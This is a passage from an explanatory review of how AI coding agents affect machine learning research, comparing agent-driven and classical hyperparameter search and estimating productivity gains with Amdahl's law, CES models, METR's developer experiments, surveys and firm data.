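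Letting the agent edit code freely changed the ranking. With Qwen, the agent limited to the 14 settings came last, behind random search, and barely improved on the starting score of about 0.991. The agent that could edit code came fifth of the nine methods. With Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent did about as well as TPE. The gap was 0.0002, about a tenth of the typical variation between seeds, though Ferreira and colleagues describe the agent as still falling short. The classical methods needed about a quarter of the time to find settings as good as the Qwen code-editing agent's.

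The limited agent seems to have been too cautious. From one trial to the next, it moved about a seventh as far through the search space as TPE did, and it almost never ran out of memory. A program like TPE keeps a numerical record of which regions led to crashes and which did well. Ferreira and colleagues think language models struggle to keep track of this over hundreds of trials.

The comparison used one task with three seeds, and the agents had no access to the web or other tools. The 24 hours also excluded the time the language models took to respond. One member of the group, Frank Hutter, develops SMAC3, so the group had some interest in classical search doing well, but it also invented the hybrid that won.

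### When there are only a few tries

Agents have done better in tests with fewer trials, even when they could change only preset settings. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) took 30 machine learning projects from GitHub and gave each method five tries at improving the original settings. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means matching the project's reported result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.31, while the best of three classical methods averaged 0.02.

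The scoring makes this gap look bigger than it is, because Huai and colleagues scored the fifth try instead of the best of the five. This puts random search at a disadvantage, since its last try is on average no better than its first, and anyone using it would keep the best one. Five tries also give TPE very little to learn from. The agents had more information because they could read the training logs.

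*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer score, based on the best result found so far at each point in the search. On hyperparameter tasks, an agent running the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.554, against 0.432 for the best classical method and 0.344 for TPE. On database tuning tasks, however, a classical method beat the agent by 0.660 to 0.525.

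Much of the agents' advantage seems to come from information about what the settings mean. When Chen, Tan and colleagues hid the names of the task and its settings, the agent's average score on six practical problems fell from 0.595 to 0.465. A classical program doesn't use the meaning of a name like "learning rate." Some of the problems used well-known teaching datasets, so the language model's training data may have included good settings for them. It would not have included any for the student's new optimizer.

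Prior knowledge probably helps most at the start of a search, before a classical program has enough results to learn from. That would explain why agents led after five tries and classical methods led after 300. Researchers in the 2020 survey typically trained fewer than 50 models, so the shorter tests are closer to ordinary research. But *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) gave each method 50 trials on four tabular datasets, and classical search matched or beat a version of Karpathy's loop on three.

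### When the agent can change anything

Newer agents have a clear advantage when good results require a different design. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapted Karpathy's task to nine new goals, such as the smallest model or the least memory, while requiring a minimum model quality. Each method got up to 100 experiments. TPE ranked last overall, behind six agent systems that used Claude Opus 5. TPE cut the model from 50.3 million parameters (learned numbers) to 26.4 million, while the agents cut it to between 13.2 and 17.8 million.

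One of the agents' designs stores a single block of layers and applies it eight times. TPE could not have found this, because it could only adjust a preset list of hyperparameters. So the result shows the value of allowing more kinds of changes, but doesn't show that agents are better at choosing hyperparameter values. Two of the six agent systems did worse than TPE when they used GPT-6 Astra, ending with larger models.

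*Automating ML for Science* (2026) compared an agent that could tune models by editing the code freely with one that could only run searches in Optuna. Both agents were Opus 4.6 and had 12 hours on eight processors. Free editing did much better on every benchmark in the comparison. But the original researchers had already tuned half of the study's 20 starting models, which left less for a search to find.

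Short trials can mislead agents as well as search tools. Chen, Ge and colleagues took six programs that agents had found using ten-minute runs and trained them for an hour. Several stayed ahead of the original program for more than 40 minutes, but by the end of the hour all six were behind it. Some had learning rates that fell to almost nothing within half an hour, which suits a short run but leaves the model learning very little for the rest of a longer one.

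Letting the agent edit freely would also be a poor choice for the student, who has to keep the network fixed. Having the agent run the same Optuna search for both optimizers would be better.

### Combining the two

The best result in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment came from their hybrid, Centaur. CMA-ES proposes every trial, but on 30% of them a language model receives the proposal, the state of the search and recent results, and can override the proposal. CMA-ES learns from the outcome either way. In one trial that set a new best score, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61. The language model changed it to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose an attention pattern that needs less memory.

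It is unclear how much the language model contributed. In the one search that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, it chose 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its trials were no more likely to succeed than the others. They may still have helped by steering CMA-ES toward better regions. But when Qwen chose as many as 80% of the trials, the score worsened from 0.9763 to 0.9902, almost as bad as the score of the agent limited to 14 settings.

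Other hybrids divide the work differently. In the study of tabular data, an agent wrote alternative versions of parts of the model and a classical search chose among them. This combination beat classical search alone on all four datasets. Chen, Tan and colleagues had an agent start the search and a classical program finish it. This did as well as using the agent throughout (0.570 against 0.569) and much better than using the classical program alone (0.475).

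Simply giving an agent a classical optimizer as a tool has been less successful. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) describes an agent that can accept, adjust or ignore the proposals of a Bayesian search program. When Chen, Tan and colleagues gave their own agent similar tools, its average score fell from 0.589 to 0.538. The agent ignored the tools in about a third of the rounds and wrote its own analysis in Python.

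### Why the usual counts can mislead

Before agents, someone who ran a search tool had usually chosen to do so, and a survey could ask them about it. Now an agent can run one without the user choosing it or knowing about it. The table shows how some hypothetical cases would appear in three common measures.

| What happened | "Did you use an AutoML tool?" | Projects that import Optuna | Downloads of Optuna |
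|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher runs an Optuna search | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| An agent chooses Optuna and runs the search | Probably no | 1 | 1 |
| An agent does this on 20 new cloud machines | Probably no | 1 | 20 |
| An agent writes an Optuna script that nobody runs | Probably no | 1 | 0 |
| An agent tunes by editing the training code | Probably no | 0 | 0 |

A survey could therefore miss a lot of automated tuning, and download counts could rise without more people taking an interest in AutoML. Import counts, like the one by Majidi and colleagues, could be too high or too low.

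Some papers already describe tuning that these measures would miss. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tuned its models with LLMTuna, the researchers' own tool, in which a language model proposes each new combination of settings. LLMTuna copies the design of Optuna's interface, but a count of established AutoML libraries wouldn't include it. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a system with which doctors could get a tuned medical AI model without having heard of hyperparameter optimization. Its agent makes up to 30 changes to the training code, tests each in a run of up to 30 minutes, and keeps only those that improve the score.

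The categories of the 2020 author survey would also be hard to apply. Karpathy's loop isn't grid search, random search or Bayesian optimization. It makes one change at a time, which looks most like manual tuning, although no person does it. A new survey would get clearer answers by asking who or what chose the settings for each trial, and how many trials there were. Public code is unlikely to provide this information. An agent's credit line shows that it changed a file, but if the agent saved only its successes, 20 improvements would look the same whether they took 25 experiments or 700.

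## How much can automating one part of research speed up the whole?

When a tool speeds up one part of a job, the other parts still take as long as before, which limits the total gain. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives that limit.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time without a tool. Let p be the share of that time that goes to work the tool can do, and let s be the speed gain on that work. With the tool, this work takes p/s instead of p, while everything else still takes 1 − p. The speed gain on the whole project, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

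> S = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Two examples with invented inputs show how the formula works. If a search tool instantly does the tuning that used to take 10% of a researcher's time, then p is 0.1, s is unlimited, and S is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If a coding agent makes half of the researcher's work five times as fast, then p is 0.5, s is 5, and S is 1/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.67.

So a perfect tool for a small task can help less than an imperfect tool for a large one. The 10% assumed for tuning is probably too high, since the earlier rough estimate was between 1% and 6% of the work on a paper. At 6%, even instant tuning would make the whole process only 1.06 times as fast.

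The law also implies diminishing returns from better tools. If the agent were 50 times as fast as the researcher at the same half of the work, instead of five times, S would rise only from 1.67 to 1.96. S could never reach 2 unless the agent also helped with the other half. Anthropic has already run into such a limit. As its staff began to produce more code, human review became a new bottleneck.

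### Adding the number of users

Amdahl's law describes one person who uses the tool. For a whole profession, let u be the share of researchers who use it. If a non-user produces 1 unit of output and a user produces S, then

> average output = 1 − u + uS

Suppose that 10% of researchers use the search tool and 95% use the agent. These shares are also invented. Average output is then 1.011 with the search tool and 1.633 with the agent. The table also shows the results with the two shares swapped.

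| Tool | Speed gain per user (S) | Extra output if 10% use it | Extra output if 95% use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool (p = 0.1, s unlimited) | 1.11 | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Coding agent (p = 0.5, s = 5) | 1.67 | 6.7% | 63.3% |

The agent with 95% uptake adds 57 times as much output as the search tool with 10%, because it has 9.5 times as many users and each gains six times as much. A survey of uptake measures only the difference in number of users. A tool that made 95% of researchers 1.05 times as fast would add less than 5% to output, which is less than the agent would add if only a tenth of researchers used it. If a tool slowed its users down (S below 1), every new user would lower the average.

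The formula applies the same S to every user, but the people who would gain most have the strongest reason to start early, so S measured on early users is probably too high for those who start later.

### When people change what they do

Amdahl's law assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, but people who can write code faster tend to write more of it.

In an example from METR (2026), an engineer works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a code change takes but doesn't speed up writing documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each, and so finishes four documents and eight code changes.

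With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Amdahl's law gives the same result when half the work is done twice as fast (p = 0.5, s = 2). The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, compared with eight hours now, a gain of 50%. The value gain, meaning how much more useful the engineer's output is, lies between the two. It is 41% if value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes.

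METR argues that this ordering holds generally, as long as people divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task. The gain on the old tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of moving time toward work that AI has sped up, while the gain on the new tasks is too high because it includes work that wasn't worth the time it took without AI. If AI makes code changes that used to take five hours each five times faster, the three figures spread out to 67%, 124% and 200%.

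The estimated speedup therefore depends heavily on whether a survey asks about people's time before or after they started using a tool. Suppose a researcher reports that an agent does 10% of the work five times as fast. Cunningham (2026) calculates in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* that, for a fixed mix of tasks, the gain is 9% if the 10% refers to time before the agent and 40% if it refers to time now.

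Tasks that nobody would have done without AI cause the largest errors. In one of Cunningham's examples, someone spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT do a literature review that would otherwise take eight hours. By that count, this person now does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But they used to skip the review, so it can't have been worth eight hours to them. Cunningham compares this to a Cadillac that now costs the same as a Toyota. People who would never have paid the old price may well buy one, but they haven't saved the full difference. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that such "Cadillac tasks" can make the gain on new tasks exceed the value gain by any factor.

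Shifting work to a tool can also slow down the tasks that remain. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) describes a programmer who spent half the time coding and half debugging. If a language model does all the coding, Amdahl's law predicts that the programmer will work twice as fast. But people may be better at debugging code they wrote themselves. If debugging the model's code takes 50% longer, the programmer works only 1.33 times as fast, and if it takes twice as long, there is no gain.

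### Models that allow for a different mix of work

Economists describe how different kinds of work combine into a result with a production function. The simplest common one is the Cobb-Douglas function. For research, it can take this form:

> Y = C^p × R^(1−p)

Y is the value of the research a person produces, C is the amount of code they write, and R is the amount of other work they do, such as reading, thinking and interpreting results. The exponent p is the share of time spent coding before AI, as in Amdahl's law. A 1% increase in code raises the value of the research by about p percent.

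In this model, the best share of time for a researcher to spend on coding stays the same however fast coding becomes. If coding becomes s times as fast, C therefore rises by a factor of s and R stays the same, so Y rises by a factor of s^p. For the hypothetical agent, that is 5^0.5, or about 2.24, compared with 1.67 under Amdahl's law. The gain is larger because the researcher writes more code than before, while Amdahl's law assumes they only finish the same amount sooner.

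Both results are special cases of a more general function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

> Y = [p × C^ρ + (1 − p) × R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

C and R are measured relative to their levels before AI, so both start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily code can replace other work. If the time needed to produce a unit of code falls by 1% relative to that for other work, the best ratio of code to other work rises by σ percent. The exponent ρ is a convenient way of writing σ.

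When σ is 0, the two kinds of work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and Cunningham shows that the CES function then gives Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, it gives Cobb-Douglas. When σ is very large, code can replace other work almost completely. For a researcher who divides time in the best way, the gain in value, U, is

> U = [p × s^(σ−1) + 1 − p]^(1/(σ−1))

For the hypothetical agent, U is 1.67 if σ is 0, 2.24 if σ is 1, and 3 if σ is 2. Nobody knows σ for machine learning research, so we can't work out how much more research gets done just from how much faster an agent makes coding.

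### Eight times as much code

Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, found a way around much of this problem by starting from how much code people produced instead of how fast they wrote it. According to Anthropic, its contributors merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024, when the rate was steady. (Merging means adding finished code to the company's shared code base.) Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and, cautiously, that AI doesn't help with anything else. In the Cobb-Douglas model, the researcher uplift is then

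> U = M^p = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

where M is the factor by which code output rose. An uplift of 2.83 means that coding agents are as useful as having every researcher work 2.83 times as fast at everything.

This figure hardly changes with σ. For each value of σ, the table shows what would have to be true at Anthropic for it to produce eight times as much code.

| σ | Speed gain on coding (s) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
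|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it once it becomes faster to write. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must be writing it more than eight times as fast, which frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, so a much smaller speed gain is enough to explain the extra code. Additional code then contributes more to research, but it takes longer to write than in the first case, and these two effects on the overall speedup nearly cancel out.

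The near-perfect cancellation is partly luck. For σ close to 1, Kwa shows that

> change in ln U ≈ p(1 − p) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, which is very close to the 8-fold rise in code output. If code output had risen 20-fold instead, U would range from 3.4 at σ = 0.5 to 6.0 at σ = 2.

If the new code is as useful as the old, the observed increase also rules out a strict form of Amdahl's law, in which code and other work must grow in fixed proportion. Even if coding took no time, a researcher who moved all their coding hours to other work could only double that work, and therefore their code. Kwa also considers values of σ below 0.5 unlikely, because they would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast and take up less than 17% of people's time.

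The result depends much more on p, the share of a researcher's time that coding used to take, than on σ. Kwa set p at a half because that was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked. If coding took a fifth of the time, the uplift is only 8^0.2, or 1.5. If it took a third, the uplift is 2, and if it took 70%, the uplift is 4.3. A time-use survey from before 2025 would narrow the estimate more than knowing σ would.

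### Is it really eight times as much?

The calculation assumes that new lines of code are as useful as old ones. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In the simple model with p = 0.5, the uplift falls below 2 if useful code increased less than fourfold. To argue for an uplift that low, critics need to show that the eightfold figure is more than double the real increase, which it could be for several reasons.

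AI may use more lines of code than people do for the same task. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa divides the eightfold increase by a central value of 1.83 to get 4.4, which gives an uplift of about 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. The newer models didn't seem much wordier than the older ones, so most of the later growth probably reflects code that does more. Still, researchers who produce that much code may stop reading it closely enough to trim it.

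AI may also speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. To estimate the effect, Kwa assumed that the two are hard to substitute for each other and gave high-stakes code a much smaller speed gain. If half of coding time used to go to low-stakes code, the eightfold increase implies that people now write it 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast, and the uplift falls to 2.49. Over the range of time shares that Kwa finds plausible, the uplift is 2.33 to 2.66, or 1.84 to 2.08 after the correction for wordiness.

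Some of the new code may be nearly useless. Kwa reports that colleagues at METR now generate plenty of code for "Cadillac tasks" that they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, or a complete second version of a statistical analysis for one sanity check. Kwa argues that this code must have some value, because a sensible person who writes it 25 times as fast would bother only if it was worth at least 1/25 as much as ordinary code. But if half the new code were worth that little, that half would double the amount of code counted while adding almost nothing to research.

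The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most valuable research. They might not, since telling an agent to write code can be more fun than thinking about a difficult result, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. As an invented example, suppose agents make coding five times as fast, and a researcher who used to spend half the day coding now spends 80% of it that way. Code output rises eightfold, and other work falls by 60%. If this is the best way to divide the day, the two kinds of work must be good substitutes (σ is about 1.9), and the uplift is 2.9. If σ is really 1, the uplift is only 1.8, less than the 2.24 the researcher would have got by still coding for half the day.

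Both versions of the example have the same amount of code and the same hours. Kwa suggests estimating σ by measuring how Anthropic's staff now divide their time, but those data alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether a shift toward coding was wise.

Nate Rush commented on a draft of Kwa's argument, and Kwa published the comment with it. Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible, but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single number. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the increase in real code is closer to 2.5 times, "and then the argument falls apart." In the Cobb-Douglas model, 2.5 times as much code gives an uplift of 1.58.

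Rush also worries more than Kwa does about who is counted in the average. Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors dropped out, even if nobody worked faster. The contributors also include engineers who build products for customers, and these engineers' code may do little for research.

Other omissions make Kwa's figure too low. Agents clearly help researchers with more than code, and if AI also made all the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. After weighing all of this, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

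Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gives a much lower estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He guesses, with low confidence, that the uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55. In the simple model, this corresponds to about 2.4 times as much useful code, which is close to Rush's figure. The disagreement therefore seems to be mostly about how much of the new code is useful, which Anthropic could study by having people or models judge samples of old and new code. Until someone does, an uplift from about 1.5 to 3 seems reasonable, and the arithmetic gives little reason to prefer either end.

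### Adding compute

Researchers also need processors to test their ideas, and coding agents don't supply those. Redwood Research combines the two with another Cobb-Douglas function:

> A = U^0.55 × K^0.45

A is the factor by which research progress speeds up, U is the researcher uplift, and K is the factor by which computing power for experiments grows. If U and K both double, so does A. If computing power stays fixed, K is 1, and an uplift of 2.83 gives

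> A = 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

This helps reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had sped up its progress by a factor well below two. Kwa points out that Anthropic was describing its overall pace, which would double only at an uplift of about 3.5.

Even 1.77 overstates how much faster the models themselves would improve. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't enlarge. The acceleration is then (2/3) × A + 1/3:

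| Researcher uplift | Speedup of research progress (A) | Acceleration of model improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 2.83 (eightfold code, half of time coding) | 1.77 | 1.51 |

An eightfold rise in code could therefore mean that models improve only one and a half times as fast, even if all the code is good.

The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are estimates based on judgment. Greenblatt also considers 0.7 and 0.3, or the reverse, somewhat plausible. With an uplift of 2.83, A would be 2.07 for 0.7 and 0.3, or 1.37 for the reverse.

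The form of the function is also uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers' work and compute with two versions of a model and got opposite results. When the model used the raw amount of compute, σ was 2.58, which makes work and compute good substitutes. When it used the number of experiments near the scale of the leading models, σ was indistinguishable from 0. In a CES function with Greenblatt's main weights and fixed compute, an uplift of 2.83 would speed up research by a factor of 1.92 under the first estimate and not at all under the second.

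Frontier labs don't keep their compute fixed, however. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which would multiply research progress by 3^0.45, or 1.6, without any help from agents. Some of this speedup could easily be credited to agents by mistake. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers also give a lab a strong incentive to buy more compute. If compute grew in proportion to an uplift of 2.83, research would go 2.83 times as fast instead of 1.77 times. Tadepalli uses this argument to dispute METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributes about 80% of a measured acceleration to AI. Counting the growth in compute separately, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

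## Do people who use coding agents get more done?

Most of the examples so far have used invented numbers for a user's speed gain. The most direct way to measure the gain is to have the same people do some of their work with AI and some without. METR has run two such experiments with software developers, but by the second, so many relied on AI that the results were hard to interpret. Overall, the evidence suggests that people who use agents now do get more done, though the gain is usually smaller than they think.

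### METR's first experiment

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their project, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they used the tools available from February to June 2025, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

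Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less |
| The developers, after the experiment | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

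The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been small, but a 20% saving is far outside the interval. Although the developers were wrong about whether AI helped, they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

Earlier experiments had found that AI saved time. In one, developers finished a simple web server 56% faster, but Becker and colleagues point out that this is a small exercise of a kind that probably appears many times in models' training data. Other studies measure output instead of time. Of the 14 studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), five counted commits or lines of code. Counting lines of code would have given the wrong result in METR's study, where developers wrote 47% more lines for each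 hour of work they had forecast when they could use AI, but took longer to finish.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model, checking its output or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's attempts. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, perhaps because someone with five years on a project can often fix a bug faster than they can explain it to the model.

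The tools behind this result are now old. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models might soon speed up the same developers, and that AI might already help a lot with small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The study's findings about uptake have held up better. Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, and they used it on about 84% of the recorded ones. Most also kept using Cursor, and some said that AI made the work less tiring. People may well adopt a tool because it makes their work easier, even if it also slows them down.

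### How uptake spoiled the second experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025. It used the same basic design as the first, but with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first experiment.

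| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, AI now sped up the original group, which it had previously slowed down, and made little difference to the new group, though both of the later intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

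Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do about half their tasks without AI. They were presumably the ones who expected the most from it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI.

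If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, an experiment can miss most of the time saved. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three, or 28% overall. If the developer leaves those three out of the experiment, it measures a saving of only 10%.

The pay had also been cut from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was busy.

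An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing people and tasks. It deliberately used assumptions that favor AI and estimated a speedup of about 20%, which its author does not offer as a best guess. Any such adjustment depends on how much AI would have helped with tasks that nobody timed.

Wide uptake therefore makes this kind of experiment less informative. When most people depend on a tool, those who still volunteer to work without it are unusual, and so are the tasks they submit. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or assigning each person to use AI for every task or for none. The second design would stop people from choosing which tasks to withhold, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

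The developers who turned down paid work to keep using AI must have valued it, but the developers in the first experiment also mistakenly thought AI was helping them.

### What people report in surveys

Surveys don't require participants to give up AI, so they avoid the problem of refusals. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

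The range comes from three versions of the question about value. Respondents estimated how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The first and third answers should match, since someone who would have needed twice as long would have produced half as much in the same time. They didn't match, so part of the range reflects how people interpret the questions.

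The sample was far from random. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's professional networks. About 2% of the people it emailed responded. It paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. People with little interest in AI had less reason to answer a long survey about it.

Respondents may also misjudge their own gains. METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group it examined. Their knowledge of the 2025 experiment may have made their answers more realistic or too cautious, or their work may suit AI less well. METR leans weakly toward the view that their answers were more realistic. It also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public work by two of them, and is confident that both had overstated their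 value gains.

The 2025 experiment gives a rough idea of how much an error of this kind could matter. The developers thought tasks took 20% less time, which would mean they worked 1.25 times as fast. Tasks actually took 19% more time, so they worked 0.84 times as fast, or about two-thirds of the speed they believed. Reducing a reported value gain of 1.4 to 2 by the same proportion would give 0.94 to 1.34. There is no strong reason to think people's errors have stayed the same size, and the newer tools are much better, so this calculation tests how fragile the survey's figures are and does not estimate the real gain.

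The trend in respondents' answers seems more believable than the exact levels. They put their value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The rise over the first year fits the change between METR's two experiments, although the starting level is doubtful in both cases.

### Why work can be three times as fast but not three times as valuable

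Much of the difference probably comes from "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them cheap. METR gives the example of an academic who spends about 10% of the working week making a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. In a 40-hour week, the website takes four hours instead of 120, and the other 36 hours of work are unchanged. The week's work would therefore have taken 156 hours without AI:

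> speed gain = (36 + 120) / 40 = 3.9

But the academic would have skipped the website without AI, so it must be worth less to them than 120 hours of ordinary work. If it is worth six hours, then

> value gain = (36 + 6) / 40 = 1.05

A small amount of this kind of work is enough to produce a large overall speedup. If it gets done 30 times faster, spending less than three hours a week on it would account for the survey's median threefold speedup.

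METR expected a larger gap between speed and value than it found. One possible reason is that value is hard to judge, so some people may have thought about speed even when asked about value.

Estimates based on chat records have a similar weakness. One such estimate is that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. It assumes that AI saves 80% of the time on about 11% of work. But people tend to use Claude for tasks it does quickly. As METR argues, someone may save 80% of the time on the memos they ask Claude to write and almost none on their other memos at work, so the estimate is probably too high.

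### From more code to finished software

Researchers can use company records to check output without relying on people's impressions. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026 and include code changes, task progress, and calendar events.

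The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't. For example, if adopters merged 30% more code by the end of a year and the other firms merged 7% more, they would attribute the difference of 23 percentage points to AI. This is valid only if the two groups would have changed by similar amounts without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the time a firm takes to approve new software depends largely on factors such as legal and security checks. If firms that were about to grow adopted AI sooner, the estimates would be too high.

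| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No clear change | No clear change |

All three increases in code were statistically significant for agents, but only the rise in commits was significant for assistants. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting tasks whose code had gone into use and completed larger projects. Both measures rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but by too little to distinguish from chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

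A count of tasks would miss some of the gain if firms had started taking on bigger ones. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no sign that tasks had grown.

Code review seems to have delayed the extra work. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. If engineers submit 23% more pull requests and each takes a hypothetical 10% longer to review, total review time rises by 35%. Most reviewers are also engineers, so the extra time comes out of their other work.

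Individual users may have gained more than the study's averages suggest. Chen and Stratton measured adoption by firm, and many engineers at a firm with agents may not have used them. If only half did, the rise in code per user would be about twice the firm's average. But including non-users would shrink the measured rise in finished work by the same proportion, so it can't explain why code rose more than finished work. Timing might explain some of the difference, because projects can take months, agents were still new for much of the period, and the records stop before the stronger models of mid-2026.

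*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern with different data. The gains from AI were large for writing code and much smaller for releasing software. Across four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not.

Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means AI substitutes poorly for the human part of the process. With that value, the CES formula would give the earlier hypothetical agent a gain of 1.78, close to the result under Amdahl's law. Kwa considers values below 0.5 unlikely at Anthropic, but the two elasticities aren't strictly comparable because Kwa's describes how well code can replace a researcher's other work.

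### Experiments with machine learning research tasks

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to what machine learning researchers do. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent helps someone rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce one of its results. This is a common research chore, which the student with the new optimizer might do to get an older method running as a baseline.

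Five members of the team each tried to reproduce ten papers, five with Codex and five without any generative AI. Half of the sessions were on award-winning machine learning papers and half on social science papers. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with Codex. The real difference was probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with Codex did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with Codex, the agent needed no help once the person had started it, so the person could presumably have done something else while it ran.

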